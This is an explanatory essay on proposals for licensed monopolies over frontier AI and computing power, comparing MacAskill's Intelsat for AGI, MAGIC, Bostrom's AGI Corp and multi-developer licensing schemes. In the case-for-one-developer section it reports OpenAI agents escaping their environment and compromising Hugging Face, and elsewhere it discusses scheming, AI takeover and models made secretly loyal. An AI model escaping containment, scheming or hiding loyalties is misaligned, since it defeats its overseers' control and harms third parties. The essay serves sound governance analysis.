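# Licensed monopolies over frontier AI and computing power, and whether they would last

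## What a licensed monopoly over frontier AI would be

A licensed monopoly is a legal right to be the only supplier of something. The government or group of governments that grants the right is the licensor, and the body that holds it is the licensee. In 1600, for example, the English Crown gave the East India Company the sole right among its subjects to trade east of the Cape of Good Hope. Some writers on AI policy have proposed a similar monopoly over frontier AI (the most capable AI models at a given time) or over the computing power that goes into it. No such monopoly exists as of December 2026.

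The proposals belong to a wider debate about whether states should decide who may build these models. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives three reasons for regulating them separately from other software. Dangerous capabilities can appear without the developer expecting or noticing them. Once a model is in wide use, its developer cannot reliably stop people from misusing it. Models can also spread quickly, which lets people get around the original developer's safeguards. The third reason matters most for a monopoly, since an exclusive right is worth little if others can obtain the model.

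Writers do not agree on what "frontier" means. Anderljung and colleagues apply the word to highly capable foundation models (models that developers train on broad data and can adapt to many tasks) that could pose severe risks to public safety. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024) applies it to models that have the largest training runs yet and may also threaten national security. A definition by capability suits a monopoly better. Under that definition, frontier training means training models at least as capable as the best existing ones. A model that only the licensee could lawfully train in one year may be ordinary two years later, so the licensor has to keep updating which models the monopoly covers.

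### Four arrangements that are easy to confuse

The mildest arrangement is a licence that any qualified firm can obtain, like a licence to run a bank. Anderljung and colleagues discussed this kind of licence for deploying frontier models and perhaps for developing them. Recent American proposals take the same form, and none of them reserves the field for one company. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) describes the Ban Superintelligence Act, under which a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would issue permits for work on "advanced" AI and decide what counts as advanced. Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed charters modelled on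 those of national banks. Congress would have to approve any AI company worth $1 billion or more and a new authority would approve the smaller ones, with a fresh decision every ten years, according to *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026).

An exclusive licence creates a monopoly because the regulator must turn away everybody but the licensee, including a rival whose work is safe, whereas under an open licence it turns away only developers who fail the safety conditions. The licensee might be a private company, a public corporation or a consortium. In each case, it agrees terms with the licensor on such things as price, safety, access and how long the licence lasts.

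In practice, an open licence can come close to a licensed monopoly. Belfield expects that if costs keep rising, only the richest companies and states will be able to afford frontier training. An open licence might then have a single holder. It would still differ legally from a monopoly, because a second applicant who met the conditions would be entitled to a licence.

In a state-run project, the government does the work itself. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, examines a scenario in which the US government brings the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive areas) into one project under its direct control. She takes no position on whether the government should do this, but she cites a 2024 report in which the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress,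 urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI.

A state-run project has no outside licensee for the government to hold to the terms of a licence, so any check on it has to come from within the state. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that Congress create a board of technical experts with binding authority over decisions such as whether to train a new model. A state-run project is also not necessarily a monopoly, since private laboratories could continue alongside it unless the government stopped them. Some designs for a single developer, such as Belfield's partnership of allied governments and companies, fall between a state-run project and an exclusive licence.

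A market leader may have no legal protection, and Nvidia is the obvious example. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) calls it the world's leading AI chipmaker. US export controls restrict where Nvidia may sell its best chips, but they do not stop other American companies from competing with it. If one of them designed better chips, no authority would have a duty to protect Nvidia's position. A licensed monopoly, however, could outlast its technical lead for as long as the licensor could enforce it, so one company's lead in a market is weak evidence about a licensed monopoly.

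### How a developer makes a frontier model

A developer starts by building or renting a data centre holding tens of thousands of specialised chips, wired together to work on one problem. People in the field call these chips and data centres "compute".

The model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. The weights start out close to random. During training, the computers feed the model a passage of text, have it predict the next token (a word or part of a word), measure the error and shift every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. They repeat this over an enormous body of text. Anderljung and colleagues remark on how broad a range of abilities this simple objective produces. Developers then train the model further, for instance to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

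Engineers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single steps of arithmetic. Belfield puts OpenAI's GPT-2 at about 2 × 10^21 FLOP and GPT-4 at 2 × 10^25, ten thousand times as much. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule or ban applies. The threshold Belfield discusses is 10^26 FLOP, about five times the compute used to train GPT-4. The Biden administration used this threshold for reporting requirements, which the next administration revoked.

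Suppose one chip manages 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. It would need 2.5 × 10^11 seconds, or about 8,000 years, to reach 10^26 operations. About 32,000 such chips could finish in 90 days. This fits Belfield's description of frontier runs as taking months and tying up much of a company's computing power, which is why a regulator might hope to notice one.

Training produces a file of weights, which holds nearly all the value of the training run and costs almost nothing to copy compared with the cost of training. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model. Security therefore matters a great deal, but in 2024 it was poor. Belfield reported that no company then met the third of five security levels set out by RAND, an American research organisation, at which a developer could probably keep out criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders. Hastings-Woodhouse cites RAND's finding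 that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing weights.

Deployment is the last step, and developers do it in two main ways. Most keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send requests through a chatbot or an API, a connection that other software can use. Others publish the weights as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run and which the developer cannot recall. Even when the weights stay private, customers can train a second model on the answers they receive, a technique known as distillation.

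### The two things a government could license

A government could grant an exclusive right to train frontier models or to supply compute. Jayapal's framework would separate these businesses by letting a company own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both. Broadband Breakfast reports that she wants to prevent chip and cloud companies from controlling the models that depend on them.

Her worry rests on the same fact that makes compute attractive to a licensor. Few organisations can assemble the advanced chips that a frontier run needs, and few companies can make them. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each dual-use good that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers. Whoever controls the supply can attach conditions to it. In Belfield's scheme, governments would let a developer build up a large concentration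 of chips only if it submitted to oversight, and a developer that refused could not carry out the run.

Belfield would use this lever to enforce rules on several developers, but it could also be used to leave only one. Hastings-Woodhouse points to the Defense Production Act, a US statute that lets the president control the distribution of materials, services and facilities for national defence. She suggests that the government might create a de facto ban on frontier training outside its own project by taking up the necessary computing resources, without nationalising any AI company. She adds that lawyers dispute how far the Act extends, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

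Controlling chips makes it easier to control training than the other way around. A company with the sole right to train frontier models would still have to buy chips, and so would other firms, because running finished models takes the same kind of hardware as training new ones. Those firms would lawfully own large stocks of chips suitable for training, and the licensor would have to check how they used them. A compute monopoly would avoid part of that problem, but it would put a much larger industry under one supplier.

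Even so, control over compute gives control over training only while frontier training needs an exceptional amount of compute. Belfield acknowledges that the case for all these institutions would weaken if extra compute stopped improving models, if algorithms became much more efficient, or if developers learned to spread a training run across many sites. Anderljung and colleagues warn that better data and new algorithms can also produce leading performance, so a regulator who looks only at compute may miss a frontier model.

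### What it would mean for the monopoly to stay intact

An exclusive licence can remain legally in force long after it has stopped keeping competitors out. Three tests determine whether the monopoly is intact.

The first test is exclusivity: nobody outside the licence supplies a product that users could substitute for the licensee's in the work the licence was meant to reserve. The loss of exclusivity is leakage, and it can happen at any stage of making a model. Someone might smuggle chips, hide a data centre, or reach the frontier with a training run that stays below the compute threshold. A thief might copy the weights, or a customer might distil the model from its answers. Foreign developers can end exclusivity without breaking the licence. A US licence has no force over a laboratory in China, and if that laboratory sells or publishes a model as good as the licensee's, the monopoly fails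 this test even if everyone in the US complies. The escape of an old model does not harm exclusivity if the licensee has moved well beyond it.

The licensor must also control the terms of the licence and set them for the purpose it stated when it granted the licence. If that purpose was safety, a licensee that writes its own safety rules defeats it, however few rivals the licensee has. Capture means control of the terms by an interest they were meant to constrain, or to serve only in part. That interest could be the licensee, a supplier, an official who uses the licence to reward friends, or a government that uses a licence shared with other governments for its own ends.

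The last test is solvency, which means the licensee can cover its costs without open-ended subsidy or reliance on military orders. The licensee fails if it would have to close without a new appropriation each year or without military customers. It can still pass if it receives a grant to build its first data centre, or sells to a defence ministry on the same terms as to other customers. A state-run project may be designed to run on public money from the start, so this test is less informative about it than about a licensee that was supposed to support itself.

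A monopoly could pass one of these tests and fail another. It might keep out every competitor while the licensee dictates the rules, or it might have an honest and attentive licensor but lose its customers to a cheaper foreign model. The failures can also make each other more likely, since a licensee that loses customers has less revenue and more reason to ask the state for help.

### The position in December 2026

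Several American companies compete at the frontier. In September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google and Meta, along with Nvidia's, signed an accord on AI with President Trump, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The accord is voluntary, relies largely on internal and external auditors, and does not protect any signatory from competition by the others. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that the signatories agreed at a meeting with officials on 3 December to hire an external auditor by the end of the month.

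Federal control over the release of models is informal. Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary system for giving the government early access to new models. Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* quotes a clause saying that the section on this system must not be read as authorizing "a mandatory governmental licensing" scheme. Officials have still held back releases. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval* covers a case in which they did so by request, and Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* covers one in which they used an export-control directive.

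Congress may write this into law after Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027. Hashim and colleagues count three serious frontier AI bills, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. They think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalize what the administration already does. AP found no clear consensus on which of the leading ideas could reach final legislation. Even if MONITOR passed, any developer that won approval could release its model, and the United States would have a licensing system with several licensees.

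## The case for one licensed developer

In September 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) linked his fears to an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused parts of its frontier work. But a company that slows down alone gives its rivals time to overtake it. Supporters of a licensed monopoly would solve this by allowing only one developer at the frontier. They expect that developer to have less reason to hurry, stop more easily, guard its model weights better and draw money and talent from several countries.

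### The race between developers

Two companies may each want six more months to test a model and still release it immediately, because neither can rely on the other to wait. An exclusive licence removes that reason to hurry, at least where the licence applies. The philosopher William MacAskill makes this argument in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He thinks most of the gains from an international project would come from a monopoly on developing AGI, together with safeguards against the leading country becoming a dictatorship.

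A monopoly would also reduce the number of separate attempts to build AGI. One reader, commenting online on Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson's *Should there be just one western AGI project*, compares each attempt to drawing a ball from an urn in which some balls are aligned systems and others are misaligned. If each attempt carried an independent 5% risk of producing a misaligned system, the chance of at least one such system would be 5% with one attempt, 14% with three and 23% with five.

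This argument also assumes that a misaligned AGI would do more harm than an aligned one could prevent. The reader thinks so because people are easy to kill or extort, and because terrorists often succeed against much stronger opponents. He would not expect a three-month head start for the aligned system to help much.

Hadshar and Davidson reply that more projects also mean more attempts at alignment. One careful laboratory might find a method that works, or produce convincing evidence that ordinary training produces systems that seek power, and the others would then change their methods. They also think a misaligned system would be more dangerous if it had no equals than if it were surrounded by powerful aligned systems. The reader answers that the careful laboratory would have to give valuable research to its competitors, and that companies have shared little such research so far.

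Neither side has data on these risks, and both treat the projects' outcomes as independent. Laboratories that use similar methods may share a flaw. If they do, having five projects instead of one adds little to either the danger or the chance of finding the solution.

A national monopoly would end the race between domestic companies but not the race with foreign developers. Hadshar and Davidson think it might make that second race worse, because the Chinese government could read centralisation as a sign that AGI matters above everything else. They add that the US government can instead use regulation to restrain racing between American companies, but it cannot regulate Chinese ones. The argument that a monopoly would reduce racing is stronger for an international monopoly, provided that the countries most able to compete join it.

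### Time to pause

MacAskill most wants it to be possible to pause during an intelligence explosion, when AI systems do the research that improves AI and progress becomes very fast. He thinks being able to stop then, even for a few months at a time, could be hugely valuable. Developers could put those systems to work on safety, so a month of delay would produce far more safety research than a month does today. The project could also develop less dangerous uses of AI first and ban some of the most dangerous ones.

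Another reader of Hadshar and Davidson's essay points out that one project is easier to stop than several because fewer people have to agree. If the single project's researchers saw early signs of scheming, in which an AI system secretly works against its developers, they could investigate before training anything more capable. A company with competitors close behind would find that delay harder to justify.

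A monopolist that can pause may still choose not to, particularly if its government set it up to beat a foreign rival. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests rules that would help. Technical staff as well as leaders could call an emergency halt, and the project would have to present a positive case for safety before each new stage of development. Staff would have to report a worrying capability well before it reached the level that requires a pause. She wrote these rules for a project under direct government control, but a licensor could make them conditions of a licence.

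How long the licensee can pause depends on its lead. If the nearest developer outside the licence is four months behind, the licensee can stop for about four months before it loses first place. A monopoly therefore allows a useful pause only if it can hold outsiders back or stay well ahead of them.

### One set of weights to guard

A thief who wants frontier weights needs to succeed only once. The reader who proposed the urn comparison gives the example of an attacker who has a 50% chance of stealing the weights from a single project. With three projects, the attacker would have to spread the effort more thinly, so the chance at each might fall to 33%. The chance of at least one theft would then be 1 − 0.67³, or about 70%.

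The reader says he made these numbers up, and the result depends on them. If the chance of theft at each of the three projects fell to 21%, the overall risk would be about the same as for the single project. He also assumes that all three hold equally capable models. If one company is far ahead, a theft from a weaker rival matters less.

Hadshar and Davidson raise a more basic objection in their essay. They agree that one project would probably be more secure than several, but they argue that what matters is whether several could be as secure as the models require. They expect that the US government could bring two to five projects up to the fourth of RAND's five security levels, and perhaps the fifth. If that is right, closing all but one laboratory would add little security.

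A single project could also have more employees to monitor for leaks. Hadshar and Davidson imagine the government replacing three laboratories of 100 employees each with one project of 1,000. They think such a project might also attract Chinese spies earlier, before it had built good defences. A commenter objects that this compares a more capable project with less capable ones. He argues that a model of a given capability is equally worth stealing whoever owns it, and that a central project would protect it better. His objection answers the point about spies better than the point about staff, since a project with three times as many employees still has more potential leaks.

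### Pooled money and talent

A joint project could spend more on one training run than any member could alone. Miles Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, calls this idea a "CERN for AI", after the European laboratory whose member states share the cost of particle accelerators. The plan would pool the resources of many countries and companies in a single civilian project, possibly spread over several sites. He thinks it deserves serious consideration but is not sure it is the right plan.

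Governments could also do things that companies cannot easily do. MacAskill suggests they promise to buy very large numbers of chips years in advance, which would let Nvidia and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC expand with less risk. Governments could commission power stations, waive environmental restrictions and change zoning rules for data centres. He expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if current trends continue.

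Part of the case for pooling talent is that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China, according to *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025). The *Blueprint* uses the figure to argue that these countries could build frontier models together, but the count includes people who have already moved to American laboratories, so it does not show that 87 leading researchers are available to them. Talent outside the United States gives Washington a reason to share a project, and could become a source of competition if it refuses.

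### Intelsat for AGI

MacAskill offers the most concrete design for an international monopoly. He calls it "Intelsat for AGI" after the intergovernmental organisation that built a global satellite network. The project would aim to build AGI, meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can, and eventually superintelligence.

It would have nine founding members. Five of them (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already share intelligence through the Five Eyes alliance. The other four (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) host essential parts of the semiconductor industry. Other countries, including Taiwan, could join later, and MacAskill would encourage China to do so. He leaves Taiwan off the list of founders to make Chinese membership more likely.

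The member governments of Intelsat for AGI would agree to stop frontier training outside the project. The project would contract the work to one or more existing companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and would own the models they made. In licensing terms, the member governments are the licensor, the project is the licensee and the companies are contractors.

The draft treaty in MacAskill's appendix contains a weaker ban than his summary does. It would let a member train a model with more than 10^27 FLOP if Intelsat for AGI approved and the member accepted checks that the model could not do much to automate AI research. A run of 10^27 FLOP would take about 320,000 chips to finish in 90 days. Intelsat for AGI could also change the threshold. The treaty would therefore allow a second frontier developer, and exclusivity would depend on how often Intelsat for AGI approved such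 runs.

The project would pay for training runs perhaps 3 or 10 times larger than they would otherwise be. This would bring AGI closer, even though the plan is meant to leave more time for safety. MacAskill accepts this because he wants the project to be far enough ahead to slow down at critical points. He warns that the opportunity may not last, since governments might struggle to invest $1 trillion in one project, let alone $10 trillion.

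Countries outside the project would have reasons to leave it alone. Any country that refrained from frontier training, and from attacking members, would be "in good standing". It would receive cheap but restricted access to the models, a share of the equity, the right to trade in AI products and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. Members would exclude countries not in good standing from AI-related trade. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2026) explains that the rewards matter because the first AGI project might become so powerful that it amounted to a world government, and a country that feared this might steal the weights, cut corners on safety or bomb the data centres.

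That fear also makes the enforcement plan less certain. A government that expects to lose its independence may not give up its own programme in exchange for cheap access and a promise. Control over chips would give the members more leverage over such a government, and the founders include several countries that the chip industry depends on. Taiwan, where TSMC makes the most advanced chips, would not be bound unless it joined or made a separate agreement.

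Two technical safeguards would protect the other founders from the United States. The project would spread its data centres across several founding countries, with half in the US, and the leaders of every founding member would hold kill switches for them. If the US tried to take over the data centres after the project had built AGI, another founder could shut them down. MacAskill concedes in a footnote that the US might refuse this arrangement. He suggests a milder version in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own.

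Kill switches do not require a monopoly. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes Plan A, in which the United States and China would each hold kill switches over the other's new data centres while continuing to regulate their own companies.

The other safeguard would be to encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders, if the technology allowed it, so that nobody could decrypt them without the consent of two-thirds of the founding members, or six if there were nine. This would protect a stored file better than a model in use, which normally needs its weights in readable form on the chips that run it. The founders would therefore have to watch those machines as well.

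MacAskill thinks the United States might accept all this because it would keep most of the control while others shared the cost. Its partners could also press it to agree by withholding chipmaking equipment or starting their own AGI programme. He thinks agreement is more likely if American leaders come to believe that an intelligence explosion is possible, but that they probably will not.

### Counting the votes

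In Intelsat for AGI, only countries could vote, and their voting power would be based on their equity. The United States would hold 52% and the other eight founders 15% between them. The project would reserve 10% for countries in good standing and sell the remaining 23% in stages to new members, companies and individuals.

Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as what goals to give the models and when to deploy them, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. If every share carried a vote, the United States, with 52%, would need another 14.7 points to reach two-thirds. The other founders' 15% would be barely enough.

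Shares that carry no vote change the result. If companies bought the whole 23% as non-voting shares, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5% of the votes, which is just over two-thirds. Because the project would sell those shares in stages, the United States would start with the same 67.5% if unsold shares carried no votes. If unsold shares did carry votes, it would reach two-thirds only once companies had bought at least 22 of the 23 points, which may seem unlikely.

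MacAskill does not say whether the reserved 10% would vote. His draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members but not for non-members in good standing, which suggests that the 10% would not vote. If so, the United States would pass two-thirds once companies held 12 of the 23 points.

| Who buys the 23% | Does the reserved 10% vote? | Points that carry votes | US share of votes |
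|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | Yes | 100 | 52.0% |
| Companies | Yes | 77 | 67.5% |
| Countries | No | 90 | 57.8% |
| Companies | No | 67 | 77.6% |

Where companies buy the shares, the only voting rule that still restrains the United States is the requirement for separate approval by the founders. The US would need the support of five of the other eight founders, so any four could block it. The draft treaty omits this rule and requires only two-thirds of the vote share for major decisions, including choosing the contractor, releasing weights, deciding whether a non-member is in good standing and amending the treaty. A United States with 67.5% of the votes could therefore amend the treaty alone. The draft also does not provide for kill switches or divided weights.

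This looks like a drafting error rather than a change of mind. The treaty could easily correct it by requiring the founders' approval again, or by measuring two-thirds against all equity, including non-voting shares. The wording matters because MacAskill's case for involving several countries depends on no one government being able to act alone. MacAskill and Hadshar use a simple model in which each democratic leader has a 20% chance of wanting to turn the project into an autocracy. If four leaders had to cooperate, the chance would be 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. If one government can outvote the rest, the chance is 20% again. The model treats the leaders as independent, although the same political movement can win elections in several countries.

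MacAskill and Hadshar defend the principle of fixed, weighted votes on other grounds. Allocating votes by population would reward whichever country added people fastest after AGI, when digital citizens might allow very rapid growth. One vote per country would give a citizen of a small state far more influence than an American, and the US would be unlikely to accept it. They want the arrangement to be temporary, and the draft treaty calls for a permanent arrangement within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever is earlier.

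MacAskill calls the proposal a work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong. He worries that, compared with well-regulated private development, an international project would be an unusual form of government, make slower and worse decisions, and concentrate power. He also says he has become more hesitant since he first wrote the proposal. He now gives more weight to the possibility that AI research by AI systems will speed up progress only modestly, and that companies will solve alignment for ordinary commercial reasons. The first would weaken the case for a monopoly by reducing the need to stop suddenly, and the second by making it less dangerous to continue.

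### MAGIC and the Pre-Training Project

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) went further in an earlier proposal, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. They proposed creating the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Everyone else would face a moratorium on training runs above 10^24 FLOP, which is a thousandth of the threshold in MacAskill's treaty and about a twentieth of the compute that OpenAI used for GPT-4. Specialised systems, such as those for medical imaging or fraud detection, could continue.

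MAGIC would start with models about as capable as GPT-4, look for designs that it could prove safe, and move on to more capable models only after it had succeeded. Its first products would be narrow scientific tools. Researchers would work in separate groups at a highly secure site, perhaps in Singapore, on computers with no connection to the internet, and could not take similar jobs elsewhere after they left. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, which employed 130,000 people at its peak, as evidence that a large project can keep secrets. But Soviet spies obtained designs from inside that project, which weakens the example.

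MAGIC's slow pace depends on a ban that works everywhere. Hausenloy and colleagues would begin with national bans in the US and a few other countries, and extend them by treaty. Signatories would order cloud-computing companies to block large training runs and would check one another's enforcement. Over time they would also track advanced chips and deny chips, designs and manufacturing equipment to countries that stayed out or broke the rules. The plan relies on compute remaining a good guide to a model's capability, and Hausenloy and colleagues would lower the compute threshold as algorithms improved. They do not discuss whether governments would agree to such a ban. If a capable country refused, MAGIC would have to give up its caution or be overtaken by an outsider, whereas MacAskill's larger training runs are meant for that situation.

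The "Pre-Training Project", a proposal in the discussion of Hadshar and Davidson's essay, would limit the monopoly to one stage. One project would do all the pre-training (the text-prediction stage) and the tests for catastrophic risks, and could do further training only for those purposes. More than five private companies would then adapt the models and build and sell products. The monopolist could not charge monopoly prices to the public or use profits from a global AI business to lobby politicians.

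This design ends the race among Western developers to train larger base models, but not the race with developers elsewhere, and it keeps competition in products. It also leaves the project with a great deal of power, since it could still train AI agents to do AI research. *AI centralization and the One Ring* considers a similar arrangement and warns that the project would remain a single point of control. Someone would have to make sure it gave every company equal access, because a project that could favour one company or cut off another would have power over all of them.

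Besides counting chips, a regulator would have to distinguish pre-training from the later training that the product companies could lawfully do. A company might use that later training to achieve much of what was meant to be reserved for the licensed developer. If the companies received the weights themselves, rather than access through the project's servers, thieves could target at least six organisations, which would remove much of the security advantage of having one developer.

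## The case for several developers under common rules

Some writers think governments should make every frontier developer follow the same safety rules and let any developer that follows them compete. In their view, rivalry between developers creates dangers that rules can reduce, but it also provides a safeguard that a licensed monopoly would remove.

Hadshar and Davidson lean towards this view in *Should there be just one western AGI project*, which they call a rough research note. They ask what would change if the US government merged the existing AGI projects or shut down all but one. By "Western" they mostly mean American, because they see no plausible AGI developers outside the United States and China.

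### One Western project or several

Teams inside a single project might still race one another, and the project would lose some useful pressure from outside competitors. Competing companies have reason to look for faults in each other's models, publish safety research that makes them look responsible, and build safer products if customers want them and can tell the difference. Hadshar and Davidson do not know whether these incentives outweigh the pressure to cut corners.

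The effect of a single American project on the race with China depends mostly on the size of the American lead. Pooling American chips in one project could lengthen that lead, but the project might be more bureaucratic and try fewer new ideas. China might also pool its own chips, or try to slow the Americans down, for instance by blockading Taiwan. Hadshar and Davidson cannot say which effects would be larger.

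They worry more about concentrated power. A single project could keep its best models for itself, whereas a company with competitors has to sell them or lose customers. Fewer people outside the project would have both the expertise and the motive to expose wrongdoing. The project would probably also become more entangled with the government, since a president can attend closely to only a few projects, and each would then be less able to check the other.

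All this would make a coup easier. Conspirators might make the project's models secretly loyal to a small group, and fewer outsiders would be able to detect this. Hadshar and Davidson admit that fierce competition could also help conspirators, by giving a chief executive an excuse to skip checks.

A government could limit the project's power by banning it from political lobbying or from investing in media companies. Hadshar and Davidson consider such rules weaker than competition, because a government can repeal them and a project with enough power might ignore them.

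Hadshar and Davidson expect a single project to have stronger defences, which would shut out many groups with modest skills. Those defences might do less against China, which has more skill and, in a race, more reason to attempt theft. One reader of their essay objects that better defences make theft harder for China too, and Hadshar and Davidson do not show that a single project's greater appeal to spies would outweigh this added difficulty.

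Their best guess is that centralising would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. They hold this view tentatively, and they think how well either arrangement is designed and run matters more than the number of projects.

Several projects would still need rules. Hadshar and Davidson suggest that a central body might have to approve the training of any significantly more capable model. To stop the leading developer from pulling too far ahead, the government could require it to offer cheap access to models close to its best. The government could also require it to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) used for its best one. Approval would be a licence to train, but more than one developer could hold one.

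### Objections to their conclusion

Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of disaster from misaligned AI below 10%, and one reader argues that their conclusion depends on this. Who holds power over AI matters only if people remain in control of it. If AI systems were likely to take over, the quality of the first project to build AGI would matter more than the number of projects.

An invented example shows how much depends on that estimate. Suppose centralising cuts the risk of an AI takeover by a tenth but raises the risk of dictatorship, if no takeover happens, from 3% to 6%. If the takeover risk starts at 10%, centralising raises the combined risk from 12.7% to 14.5%. If it starts at 50%, centralising lowers the combined risk from 51.5% to 48.3%. Hadshar and Davidson say they have not modelled this trade-off.

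Another reader thinks the essay omits the biggest consideration, that centralising would probably slow AI development a great deal. The reader cites nuclear fusion, where progress slowed after one reactor design won most of the government funding. Someone else replies that fusion had to wait for better magnets and other materials. One co-author answers that slowing development through bureaucracy would also make the project less competent, and safety work needs competence. MacAskill expects his joint project to bring AGI closer, so even people who favour centralising disagree about whether it would speed up or slow down development.

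Another reader objects that several companies would be only as secure as the weakest of them. Common rules would therefore have to bring every company up to the required standard.

One reader opposed a central project for a different reason, doubting that the Trump administration would appoint a leader who took the dangers seriously. But the same administration would choose the officials who enforced common rules, so this is also a reason to doubt that those rules would work.

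### Open Global Investment

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, wants AGI to be developed by companies with shareholders all over the world. A government would set safety rules for these companies and promise not to seize them. He thinks the industry already works roughly this way. He takes no side on whether there should be one such company or several.

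In the version with several companies, anyone who could raise the money and meet the government's rules could enter. In the one-company version, the US government would favour a single listed firm, "AGI Corp". It could subsidise the firm, restrict competitors' access to advanced chips and waive antitrust law so that AGI Corp could buy its competitors. In an appendix, Bostrom says the United States could also require a licence to run an AGI project and grant one only to AGI Corp. The firm, which would have foreign shareholders, would then hold a licensed monopoly.

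Bostrom relies on those shareholders to protect the company's independence. Foreign governments and their citizens could buy shares, perhaps up to 20% for any one country, and charities could hold shares for people too poor to invest. Influential shareholders in many countries would lose money if the US government seized AGI Corp, so they would have reason to resist. Multinationals use a similar tactic when they build in countries with weak courts and invite prominent local families to invest. Foreign owners would also have less reason to sabotage the project or race against it.

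AGI Corp could keep some of its data centres and intellectual property abroad. Its American data centres could also have kill switches like those in MacAskill's plan, which would let the centres run only while enough foreign governments kept sending coded messages. In Bostrom's example, two-thirds of those governments could stop the work by acting together, but no single government could stop it alone.

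He argues that all this would be fairer than a nationalised American project, which would exclude 95.8% of the world's population. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everybody has an equal share and approaches 1 when one person has everything. Both are very unequal, but the nationalised project scores about 0.96 even if every American has an equal stake, against perhaps 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide share ownership.

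Even if many people hold shares, a few may hold most of the votes. In Bostrom's example, class A shares carry one vote each, class B shares 10 and class C shares 1,000, and founders might receive some of the class C shares. In a company with 999 class A shares and one class C share, the owner of the class C share would outvote all the other shareholders together. Bostrom says the numbers are only examples and that votes should ideally be spread widely too. A country limited to 20% of the shares could still hold most of the votes unless its votes were also limited.

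Dispersed ownership also does more to protect the company than to uphold the terms of its licence. A politician with shares in AGI Corp has a personal reason to oppose both seizing the company and imposing a safety rule that would reduce its profits. Bostrom would let the government block products and halt development, but the officials using those powers might be shareholders.

### Competing certifiers

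Bostrom leaves most of the safety rules to government. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Dean Ball, 2025) would give much of that work to private certifiers.

A legislature would create a commission, which would license several private organisations to write safety standards and certify developers. Certification would be voluntary. A developer that wanted it would choose a certifier, which would audit it once a year. In return, the law would shield the developer from tort claims (lawsuits for wrongful harm) when other people misused its models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

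Developers might all choose the most lenient certifier. Ball answers that the commission could revoke a negligent certifier's licence, and all its clients would then lose their protection, including those that had behaved well, so each client would have a reason to avoid a lax certifier. The threat is less convincing if one certifier certifies most frontier developers, because the commission might hesitate to expose them all to lawsuits at once. And a handful of frontier developers may not provide enough work for many certifiers.

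Ball prefers this scheme to a central government regulator partly because he fears that AI companies or other interest groups could capture such a regulator. Lawyers or health workers, for example, might press it to require that a licensed professional review any AI output that competed with their work. He also expects competing certifiers to offer standards suited to startups and open-weight developers.

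Certification would be optional, so developers could enter the market without anyone's approval. The commission would decide only who could certify them. But Ball expects certification to matter to corporate customers, especially in regulated industries, and a developer without it might struggle to sell to them.

### An industry body modelled on FINRA

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a single American standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices stockbrokers under a federal agency's supervision. The AI industry would probably provide most of the new body's funding, and its board would include independent technical experts and open-source representatives.

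The standards body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any developer whose model scored highly enough would count as a "Frontier Lab". At first, these developers would volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, frontier models from any country would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. Less capable models would be exempt.

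The body would therefore control entry to the American market for frontier models. It would decide which models counted as frontier models, and later whether developers could release them. Anyone could still train a frontier model, though Hassabis suggests the body might coordinate a slowdown among the Frontier Labs if the danger became serious enough.

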